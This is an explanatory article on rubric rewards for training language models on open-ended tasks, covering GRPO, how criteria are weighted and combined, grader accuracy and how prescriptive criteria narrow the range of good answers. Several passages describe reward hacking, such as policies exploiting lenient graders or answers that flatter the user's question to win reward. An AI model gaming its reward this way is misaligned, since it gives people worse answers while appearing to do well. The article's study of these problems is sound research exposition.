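# Rubric rewards for open-ended tasks, and their effect on the range of ideas a model explores

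## Tasks without one right answer, and learning from scores

Rubric rewards are scores for training language models on tasks that have many good answers and no automatic check. A grader, usually another language model, compares each answer with a written list of criteria, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The approach spread in 2025, when reinforcement learning had worked very well on mathematics and code and developers wanted to extend it to planning, advice and writing.

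An arithmetic problem has one right answer, which a program can check instantly. But there is more than one good plan for finding out why wild bees are disappearing from a valley. One might follow marked nests for two summers, while another might compare museum specimens from the 1950s with bees caught today, and a careful referee might give both the same score. The range of good answers is even wider when the task is to write a short story.

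Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, name three properties that many open-ended tasks share: no automatic verifier exists for overall quality, an answer has to meet several requirements at once, and each request has many valid responses. With several requirements, an answer can fail in several ways. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues for distinguishing these failures, because a plan may be valid but incomplete, or complete but badly presented, and a single pass-or-fail verdict treats the two alike. Because many responses are valid, training that pushes a model toward one kind of good answer can make the other kinds disappear without lowering the score.

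### How a language model learns from a score

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each reply is a draw from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*. Training repeats three steps. The policy produces an answer, together with any reasoning or actions that come before it, and this whole sample is a *rollout*. A program or another model scores the rollout, and the score is the *reward*. An update then changes the policy's parameters slightly so that high-reward answers become more probable and low-reward answers less so. The policy learns only from the rollouts it samples, so an approach it would produce once in a million tries will almost certainly never appear in training or earn a reward, however good it is.

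Many rubric-trained models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in its paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, in proportion to each answer's *advantage*, its distance from the average in standard deviations. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average instead. Since only differences within the group count, the policy learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer gets the same score.

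A reward is a stand-in for quality, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may find ways to raise the reward without making the answer better in the intended sense. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A common way to limit it is the *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of the starting model. Developers vary the strength of this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set it at 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the penalty resisted sudden changes more than gradual ones. The penalty helps preserve whatever variety the starting model had, but it applies to good departures as well as bad ones, so an answer that the starting model would hardly ever give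 becomes harder to learn.

### Rewards from a program, rewards from preferences

A program can score answers to mathematics and coding problems. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI had its model put the final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. Rewards computed this way are called *verifiable rewards*. Trained with only these and a reward for correct formatting, the company's R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition.

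R1-Zero's developers rewarded only the end result, not the reasoning, because they hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The model's results are consistent with that hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. A reward for the final answer alone is called an *outcome reward*, while a reward for a step toward that answer is called an *intermediate reward* or *process reward*. Intermediate rewards have their own difficulties.

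The method works only when a program can check the answer, and a short story has no single correct version to check against. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For those tasks, it relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

The older substitute for a program is a *reward model* learned from preferences. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a model trained on many thousands of these choices learns to predict them and can then score any new answer. The judges were originally people, but DeepSeek-AI used another language model as the judge when training its reward model for helpfulness. It asked the judge about each pair four times, randomizing the order of the answers, and kept only the pairs with a clear preference. That left 66,000 pairs, and the developers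 also kept the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length overall.

Preferences are attractive because developers can collect them in any domain, simply by sampling several answers and having someone choose, as Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. But the label records only that answer B beat answer A. The reward model has to infer whether B was more accurate, kinder or just longer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit to superficial features such as response length, formatting and annotators' biases. DeepSeek's care over length was a precaution against this. Even so, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because it had found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

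### What a rubric is

A *rubric* is an explicit list of criteria, often weighted, that sets out the reasons for a score before the score is given. A model called the *grader* decides whether an answer meets each *criterion*, and its decisions produce a single number, the *rubric reward*. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, also require that the criteria be in plain language, be clearly related to one another, divide into independent units, and allow a check that a different grader could repeat. Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, which a program checks.

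Rubrics differ in how finely they divide a judgment. A *holistic* rubric yields one overall score, so the bee plan gets 7 out of 10. An *analytic* rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as feasibility and rigor. An *atomic* rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions, such as "the plan states what result would count against its main hypothesis". Chen and colleagues adapt this scale from educational assessment and regard the holistic form more as a forerunner of rubrics than as a rubric itself. Some specialists in education say a rubric has to describe what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion, and they consider a list of yes-or-no items only a checklist. Researchers working on language models ignore that distinction, and many of their best-known rubrics are atomic. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria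 for 5,000 conversations, about ten for each.

Splitting grading into smaller checks does not always give better judgments. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on tasks where completeness matters, in which graders who had a detailed rubric but gave one overall verdict did better than those who graded item by item. Separate checks can make it harder to notice what an answer leaves out.

Any of these kinds can apply to the finished answer or to the steps that led to it. People usually judge the steps to catch correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

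### From the classroom to the training run

In education, a rubric is a scoring guide, and teachers have long disagreed about how rubrics affect original work. In *Against Rubrics*, Swierczek and Bechter draw on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's attack on rigid scientific method to argue that rubrics can impose unnecessary constraints, and they call for assessment that leaves more room for creativity. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) found that several critics of rubrics relied on anecdote or personal experience.

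According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, that review sorted the complaints into five groups, including standardization and "criteria compliance", and found little empirical support for any of them. The remaining complaints largely disappeared where teachers used the rubric to guide work in progress instead of to award a final mark. This finding is less reassuring for machine training, where the reward is only a final mark and an algorithm adjusts the model thousands of times to raise it. Some training methods come closer to the classroom practice by using criteria as *guidance*, which means placing them in the policy's prompt during training and removing them later.

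Written criteria entered language-model training largely through safety work. Wolfe attributes this to how often safety rules change: each change means adjusting or re-collecting the data for a preference-trained reward model, whereas anyone can edit a written rule. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model judge answers against a short list of broad principles. In 2024, the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke the desired safety behavior into small propositions that developers could combine. According to Chen and colleagues, this substantially reduced needless refusals while the model stayed helpful. Evaluation also moved toward written criteria. In 2023, researchers began asking strong language models to score answers along stated dimensions, and by 2024 a method called TICK turned each instruction into its own yes-or-no checklist.

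In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write criteria for each prompt in medicine and science, then trained another model on the resulting scores. *EvoRS* (2026) traces this line of work to rubrics that developers generate or update during training.

### Exploring during training, varying afterward

Any of these rewards can narrow a model's exploration, the diversity of its answers, or both. *Exploration* means trying answers or approaches, during training or a search, that the policy would seldom produce by default. A model that explores too little may never find a better kind of bee plan. *Diversity* is how much answers to the same prompt differ, in wording or in underlying approach. Ten bee plans in ten styles that all rely on marked nests are diverse in wording only. If the trained model's answers lack diversity, a user who asks for ten plans gets the same plan ten times.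 A sharp fall in diversity as training or search goes on is called *diversity collapse*.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) points out that a policy can have either exploration or diversity without the other. A policy that spent every round of training on eight copies of whichever answer it had tried least so far would explore a great deal, but its answers within each round would not be diverse. If it instead gave the same eight different answers in every round, its answers would be diverse but it would not be trying anything new.

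Their experiments on competition mathematics, with two small models from the Llama and Qwen families, showed a much milder version of the split. A bonus for answers that had been rare over the course of training helped the policy solve its training questions more than a penalty for repetition within a group did, but the penalty left the answers more varied. On questions the model had not yet solved, groups of eight contained an average of 5.39 distinct answers with the repetition penalty, 4.86 with the rarity bonus and 4.81 with plain GRPO. Song and colleagues think that in practice each kind of variety tends to help the other, though neither guarantees the other.

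Counting distinct answers this way depends on knowing when two answers are the same. That was easy for the mathematics questions, and the starting models gave fewer than fifty distinct answers to each on average. Nobody can list all the distinct plots a short story could have, and Song and colleagues restrict their algorithms to verifiable tasks. The distinction carries over to open-ended work, but there is no particular reason to expect the same numbers.

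### More feedback, less room

A vague rubric gives the policy little to learn from. If the only criterion is "the plan is sound" and all sixteen plans in a group pass, they get the same score and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow eleven different scores, so good plans can score higher than mediocre ones. Gunjal and colleagues provide some evidence that more specific criteria help. A model they trained with the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than models trained with criteria specific to each prompt. They attribute this to the generic criteria missing what particular prompts required.

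Yet an added criterion can also dictate part of the answer's method or content. "The plan can rule out bad weather as the cause" leaves the method open, but "The plan follows marked nests" requires a particular method, so the museum plan loses marks even though it is also good. A *prescriptive criterion* requires a particular method or content that other good answers would do without. Graders may think such a criterion is excellent because it is concrete and easy to check.

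Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *QUBRIC* when they tried to make rubrics more specific. They found that open-ended prompts yield vague rubrics. Naive attempts to narrow the prompts introduced fabricated references that no model could verify, so every response failed and training received no signal. They instead rewrote each prompt as a concrete scenario, built around key points from a stronger model, and designed the criteria together with the question. This makes answers easier to grade, but partly because the questions are less open.

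## How a list of criteria becomes a reward

### One training step

Suppose a model is prompted for a plan to reduce missed appointments at a rural clinic where one patient in five doesn't show up. The rubric has three criteria. The plan should address a likely reason these patients miss appointments (weight 5), be something the clinic's current staff can carry out (weight 3), and include a way for the clinic to tell whether it worked (weight 2).

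The policy writes four plans. For each plan, the grader checks one criterion at a time and answers yes or no, which makes twelve verdicts in all. The training program then adds up the weights of the criteria that a plan meets and divides by the total weight:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps long and short rubrics on the same scale. GRPO then compares the four rewards. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.21, so a plan with a reward of 0.8 has an advantage of (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.21, or about 0.5.

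| Plan | Likely cause (5) | Present staff (3) | Way to check (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: match appointments to the bus timetable and count missed visits | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B: match appointments to the bus timetable | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C: buy a minibus and hire a driver | yes | no | no | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| D: put up posters in the waiting room and count missed visits | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.9 |

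Plans C and D have opposite faults. The minibus would get patients to the clinic, but there is nobody to drive it. The posters are easy to put up but unlikely to change anything. Both plans get a reward of −0.9, which doesn't show which criterion each one missed. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that the grader's measurements contain this detail, but the training algorithm receives only their weighted total. Other weights would break the tie, but the policy would still get a single number for each plan. Weights of 5, 3 and 1 give a different reward for each of the eight combinations of verdicts, while 5, 3 and 2 give only seven different rewards because 3 + 2 = 5.

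The update makes plans A and B more likely and plans C and D less likely. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, as *Focal Reward* (2026) notes. The update therefore discourages plan D's sensible sentence about counting missed visits as much as it discourages the posters. It encourages plan A's similar sentence, and over many groups these accidental effects partly cancel out. GRPO also limits the size of each update. With the settings in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), changing a token's probability by more than 20% in the direction its advantage favors brings no further gain.

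Real training steps need much more grading. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used 32 prompts per step, four answers per prompt and an average of 11 criteria per answer, or about 1,400 verdicts per step. Computing the rewards took 70–80% of each step's time.

### Other ways to combine the verdicts

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria, as plan D does. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an alternative that groups criteria so that an answer earns their combined weight only by meeting all of them. If the clinic's first two criteria formed such a group, plan C would drop from 0.5 to 0 and plan D to 0.2. A *veto* is harsher because failing one critical criterion cancels the whole reward. A veto on the likely-cause criterion would reduce plan D's reward to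 0. But vetoes remove partial credit, so if every plan sampled for a prompt fails the critical criterion, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The sum also treats criteria as independent when some depend on others. Plan D earns two points for measuring the effect of its posters, even though the posters will probably have no effect. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes GEAR, a method that builds a graph of the dependencies among a prompt's criteria and adjusts the credit for each criterion before adding it up.

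Many rubrics include mistakes to avoid. The usual approach gives each mistake a negative weight, divides the total score by the sum of the positive weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the clinic's rubric takes off 4 points for turning away patients who have missed an earlier appointment. A plan that meets all three criteria but turns those patients away would get 0.6. A plan that offers only a way to check the result, and also turns them away, would get −0.2, which clipping raises to 0, so further mistakes would not lower its reward.

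Gunjal and colleagues instead phrased these criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. But a vague answer can also earn this credit, because it says too little to make the mistakes.

Instead of using a formula, developers can have the grader read the whole rubric and give the answer one overall score, say from 1 to 10. This is called *implicit aggregation*, while the weighted sum of separate verdicts is called *explicit aggregation*. Implicit aggregation needs one grading call per answer instead of one per criterion, and nobody has to choose numerical weights, but developers can no longer see exactly how much each criterion contributed to the score.

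Another option is to change how rewards are combined after grading. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total within the group, whereas *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them. This keeps different combinations of rewards from getting the same advantage. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) normalizes each dimension of a rubric separately, where a dimension may contain several criteria. Otherwise, dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the total, and the policy can raise its reward while neglecting the other dimensions.

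If each of the clinic's criteria counts as a dimension, the advantages become 1.4 for plan A, 0.1 for plan B, −1.4 for plan C and −0.1 for plan D. This breaks the tie between C and D but discards the weights. Plan D (the posters) now scores well above plan C (the minibus) because it meets two criteria and plan C meets only one. Multiplying each normalized criterion by its weight before adding would put plan C back at −0.9 and plan D at −1.0.

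### *Rubrics as Rewards*: medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues compared implicit and explicit aggregation in training. They assembled about 20,000 medical prompts, half of them on diagnosis, and about 20,000 science prompts, mostly in physics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and each criterion belonged to one of four categories, which set its weight in explicit aggregation. *Essential* criteria (weight 1.0) covered facts or safety checks that an answer needed to be valid, *important* ones (0.7) covered key reasoning and completeness, *optional* ones (0.3) covered useful extras, and *pitfall* ones (0.9) covered common mistakes.

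One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The essential criteria require the answer to apply a particular formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents. An important criterion requires it to explain why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first. A science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. These questions need explanation, but they are much less open than the request for a clinic plan, so success on them is only indirect evidence about tasks with many equally good answers.

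The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It trained for 300 steps, writing 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers compared the rubric methods with two simpler rewards. In one, the grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the other, it gave that score after comparing the answer with a reference answer. Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat scoring without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage over scoring against a reference answer was small but consistent. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret but can be brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice to developers.

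The 31% figure is a generous measure of what rubrics add because the rubrics contained information from the reference answers, which the grader without a rubric never saw. In a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of using a rubric from the effect of that information, the researchers trained the policy on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
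|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without reference answers raised the score by 8.1 points, and using reference answers to write them added another 3.9. Rubrics therefore seem to help on their own, at least on a test that itself uses rubrics.

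The details of the rubric mattered less. Training with only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, and removing the category labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were not very good, because writing a useful one means anticipating how the model will fail.

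### Rubicon: writing and the humanities

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies rubrics to more open-ended tasks. Its system, Rubicon, uses more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both together. Some rubrics apply to a whole type of task and others to a single prompt. The rubrics often use graded levels instead of yes-or-no items. For example, under a rubric for plain, restrained storytelling, the grader scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5.

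Huang and colleagues treat the weighted sum as a baseline and add several adjustments. Once an answer does well enough on one dimension, further gains there add less reward, which encourages balanced improvement. Another adjustment widens the gaps between high-scoring answers, whose rewards would otherwise bunch together. The system can also account for criteria that reinforce or conflict with each other. Finally, it uses vetoes, mainly against reward hacking. An answer gets zero if it praises itself or opens by praising the user's question.

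Before training, Huang and colleagues tested the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on candidate prompts and dropped those on which it scored very high or very low. Training on just over 5,000 examples then raised its average on seven benchmarks for writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following from 65.29 to 70.50. DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size, averaged 68.08. The gains on the two writing benchmarks were 4.1 and 4.5 points. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain would be 3.9 points instead of 5.2. These results are for the whole recipe, so it's unclear how much the vetoes or any other adjustment contributed.

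The model got slightly worse at IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as word limits. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), an outside comparison, also found losses on IFEval and the similar IFBench alongside gains on several open-ended benchmarks. Huang and colleagues had already noticed this conflict and call it the "seesaw effect". Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, and training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2. They therefore trained in stages, first on strict instructions and then on creative and social tasks, which they present as a practical fix and not a definitive solution. Average performance on reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, although the coding score fell by 4.3 points.

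### HealthBench and RubricHub as sources of rubrics

Good rubrics are expensive when experts write them. OpenAI released HealthBench as a benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the standard grader, but its criteria also work as rewards. Physicians wrote them, and some subtract points. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations and tested it on the remaining 1,000, which are the benchmark's hard subset. The model's score rose from 0.147 to 0.446, or to 0.500 when it graded itself during training, compared with 0.462 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Self-grading also shortened each training step by up to 30%.

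This is an impressive gain from 4,000 examples, but the training and test criteria came from the same project, so some of the improvement may be due to the model learning what HealthBench's physicians tended to look for. The trained model's answers became more complete and took better account of context, but they also became longer, less clear and less concise.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the cost of physicians by having language models write rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Medicine and science each make up 27% of the collection, and the rest is instruction-following, writing and general chat. For each question, several models wrote criteria after seeing sample answers, and another step merged their lists. A model then compared two excellent answers and added criteria that could distinguish an exceptional answer from an excellent one. The medical and writing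 rubrics average more than 30 criteria per question. Even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, scored only about 0.6 on average, which left room for a policy to improve.

Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate answers that scored well on the rubrics, and then used the rubrics as rewards. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 36.0 to 70.4, but imitation alone had already brought it to 66.9, so reinforcement learning added little there. They also tested the rubrics more directly by keeping the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replacing only the rubrics. This raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1, which was a bigger difference than Gunjal and colleagues got from any of their changes to rubric design.

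Creative-writing scores need particular caution. Huang and colleagues reported a score of 81.9 for Rubicon on the third version of the Creative Writing benchmark, while Li and colleagues reported 66.8 for the same model on what appears to be the same test. The gap may reflect different graders or settings, but it is several times larger than the gain Huang and colleagues reported from training.

### How often graders are right

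One wrong verdict can reverse a training signal. Suppose the grader wrongly marks plan B as not addressing a likely cause of missed appointments. Plan B's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3 and its advantage from 0.5 to −1.1, so the update discourages the second-best plan. The error also raises the advantages of plans C and D from −0.9 to −0.3. If a grader is right nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, it gets all twelve verdicts right only 28% of the time.

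The best graders in 2026 were about that accurate or somewhat better on clear criteria. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,458 pairs of outputs and criteria. They scored graders by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so random guessing scores 50%. On research reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.7%, close to the human reference score of 94.5%. On much longer records of coding agents' work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, against 90.5% for people. The graders' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full success and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Different graders mostly made different mistakes, and the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding.

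Those results probably overstate how well graders perform on open-ended work, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preference or that nobody could verify from the available evidence. Such criteria are hard to avoid when judging a short story.

Disputed criteria are much harder to grade. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether answers had followed instructions, keeping only cases on which four graders had initially disagreed. GPT-4o, a common choice of grader, scored 84.4% on the easier cases and 56.0% on the hard ones, barely above chance. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard cases, at 84.8%, but it may have benefited from being one of the two models whose agreement determined the correct labels for those cases. People who checked a sample of 160 labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of them.

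Studies disagree about whether grading one criterion at a time improves accuracy enough to justify the extra calls. Pan and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2%, compared with checking the whole list in one call. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because they started with criteria on which whole-list grading had produced disagreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear difference on HealthBench or on a set of chemistry answers, with accuracy between about 70% and 80% either way. Peng and colleagues found that grouping criteria had small, mixed effects on research reports but caused large losses on coding records once a call contained four or five criteria. The length of the material may explain some of the difference between studies, since a grader has to search a long record for evidence on each criterion.

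Asking the grader to explain itself before answering helped more consistently, adding 7 to 9 points in Pan and colleagues' tests. Taking a majority vote over three to five runs also helps, according to Peng and colleagues, but it removes only random errors, and a grader can be consistently wrong. In *Rubricon* (2026), a different project from Rubicon, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those repeated verdicts were wrong.

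Training with an imperfect grader can still produce a useful policy. When Li and colleagues replaced their usual grader with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the trained policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench instead of 66.2, still far above the untrained model's 22.8. Random errors partly average out over many criteria and prompts, but consistent leniency doesn't, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Leniency also distorts comparisons between papers that use different graders. Ye and colleagues had three graders score the untrained Qwen3-32B on the hard part of HealthBench. GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147, Kimi K2 gave it 0.250, and Qwen3-32B, grading itself, gave it 0.288.

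## Where criteria come from and which good answers they exclude

Even a grader that makes no mistakes will mark down good plans if a criterion requires the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic's patients miss appointments mostly because of the bus timetable, and someone adds a fourth criterion, "The plan sends text reminders" (weight 5), to the rubric. The criterion sounds sensible and is easy to check.

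If none of the four plans in a group sends reminders, the new criterion has no effect on training. It shrinks every reward by a third but leaves the advantages unchanged. It starts to affect training when the policy happens to write a plan that meets it. In the table below, plan E, which sends text reminders and counts missed visits, replaces the minibus plan.

| Plan | Advantage with the original criteria | Advantage with the reminder criterion added |
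|---|---|---|
| A: match appointments to the bus timetable and count missed visits | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| B: match appointments to the bus timetable | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D: put up posters and count missed visits | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| E: send text reminders and count missed visits | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The update now encourages plan E as strongly as plan A. It also slightly discourages plan B, even though plan B would get patients to the clinic and plan E would only remind them of appointments they can't get to.

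"The plan removes the main cause of missed visits" is a fairer criterion. The bus plans meet it here, and a reminder plan would meet it at a clinic whose patients mostly forget. But criteria that leave the method open are often harder to check. For this one, the grader has to work out what the main cause is, and graders may disagree.

### Four sources of criteria

Experts can often tell a requirement from a habit, but their own habits can still end up in a rubric. For *ComplexConstraints*, a benchmark and training set from the data company Surge AI, an expert wrote each prompt and a reference response. Experts then wrote the rubric against that response, and a second expert reviewed it. A reference response keeps criteria concrete, but rubric writers can mistake anything it does well for a requirement. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard.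 Before writing any criteria, the rubric writers read several model responses and restated in their own words what the user wanted and why. Reading several responses makes it easier to notice that good ones can differ.

A language model can also write criteria from a reference answer, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. This works well when every correct answer has to contain the same facts, such as the dose of sodium bicarbonate in the medical example. It is riskier for the clinic plan. If the reference plan includes text reminders, the model may make them a criterion, because it has no example of a plan that succeeds without them.

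A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone can't copy a reference answer, but it has to rely on what it already associates with the task. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that such rubrics typically check surface qualities such as clarity and coherence. These criteria exclude few good plans but let many bad ones through. If the model did write a more specific criterion about missed appointments, it would probably name the usual remedy, reminders.

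The fourth source is a comparison between a strong answer and a weak one, from which a model writes criteria that separate the two. Chen and colleagues treat these criteria as a separate type, and *RubricHub* includes some. Such criteria can pick up differences that have nothing to do with why one answer is better. If the better of two clinic plans happened to send reminders, the rubric could reward reminders even though the plan was better because of its realistic staffing. Comparing many pairs reduces this risk, unless the strong answers all come from the same model and reflect its tendencies.

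### Research plans graded on criteria from one paper

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, took each task and its criteria from the same published paper. The researchers wanted to train models to write research plans in fields where running the proposed experiments would be slow, expensive or unethical, so they used existing papers as a source of feedback.

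Meta's Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three novel insights from each paper. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem the paper's authors had faced, 15 criteria for judging a plan, and a reference plan based on the paper. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten criteria and selected the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning. The researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

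The instructions for this process told the model to write criteria that any solution must meet and to leave out minor details, because a problem might have several valid solutions. But they also said that the research goal should test whether another researcher could come up with the paper's specific insight.

One of the resulting goals is to build a system that automatically improves the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Five of its criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Three others come close to describing one particular method. They require the system to learn by trial and error, as people do, to vary its trials, and to decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation.

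The untrained model instead proposed a system that would log how language models used the tools, look for mismatches with the documentation, and then draft and test corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 marked this plan down on all three criteria, objecting that it used "passive monitoring rather than active experimentation". The objection is partly fair, since logs mostly cover uses that somebody has already tried. Requiring the stopping rule is harder to defend, because a system could just as well stop when the models' success rate with the tools levels off. The grader's instructions allowed for different design choices, but that instruction is hard to follow when the criterion itself specifies one.

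In training, Qwen3-30B wrote eight plans for each goal, with the KL penalty switched off to encourage exploration. A frozen copy of the starting model graded them. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost, and marked the criterion met only if it found no violation. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

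Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts' average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, a clear but moderate improvement. They also thought the plans had become more complicated. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which rated cost-efficiency as improving during training while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as getting worse. The form of the rubric probably contributed too, because a plan earns credit for covering each of ten items and gains much less from leaving out an unnecessary step.

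Experiments with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, help separate the effects of specific criteria and general guidelines. Before training, its plans met 12.0% of the criteria, according to Claude Sonnet 4. Training raised this to 20.9% with only the general guidelines, 19.8% with only the specific criteria, and 29.7% with both.

This comparison favors the full method because the test used the same kind of grading as the training, so the researchers also had three language models compare the plans directly. These judges preferred the fully trained model's plans to those of the model trained with only general guidelines in 63.4% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 16.2%. Adding specific criteria seems to have produced better plans that were harder to carry out, though the fully trained model had also trained for 200 steps instead of 100.

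### What a rating of "necessary" means

The experts also rated the criteria from 1 to 5. A 3 meant a design choice or useful extra that a good plan could do without, and a 4 meant something a good plan would probably need. They gave 84% of the criteria a 4 or 5, so a typical list of ten includes one or two that a good plan could skip.

Rating a criterion as necessary also doesn't test whether plans without it would fail. The experts read each criterion and judged its importance to the goal, but nobody tried promising plans that lacked the feature. A doctor who has only ever reduced missed appointments with text reminders might believe reminders are necessary even if other methods would also work.

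Based on the study's averages, "necessary" seems to have been a fairly loose label. Experts judged that the untrained model's plans missed about 26% of the criteria. They rated only 16% of criteria below 4, so at least roughly 10% must have been both supposedly necessary and missing from the plans. Yet those plans averaged 7.31 on a scale where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. A better test would take several successful solutions to the same problem and grade each on criteria drawn from the others.

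The harm from one paper's preferences may be smaller than the documentation example suggests, because the policy never sees the criteria and trains on thousands of papers. If one paper's criteria favor trial and error and another's favor passive monitoring, these preferences partly cancel out, and the policy mostly learns what the criteria have in common. Consistent with this, a model trained only on medical goals improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals, although the medical criteria are unlikely to have taught it the methods machine-learning researchers prefer.

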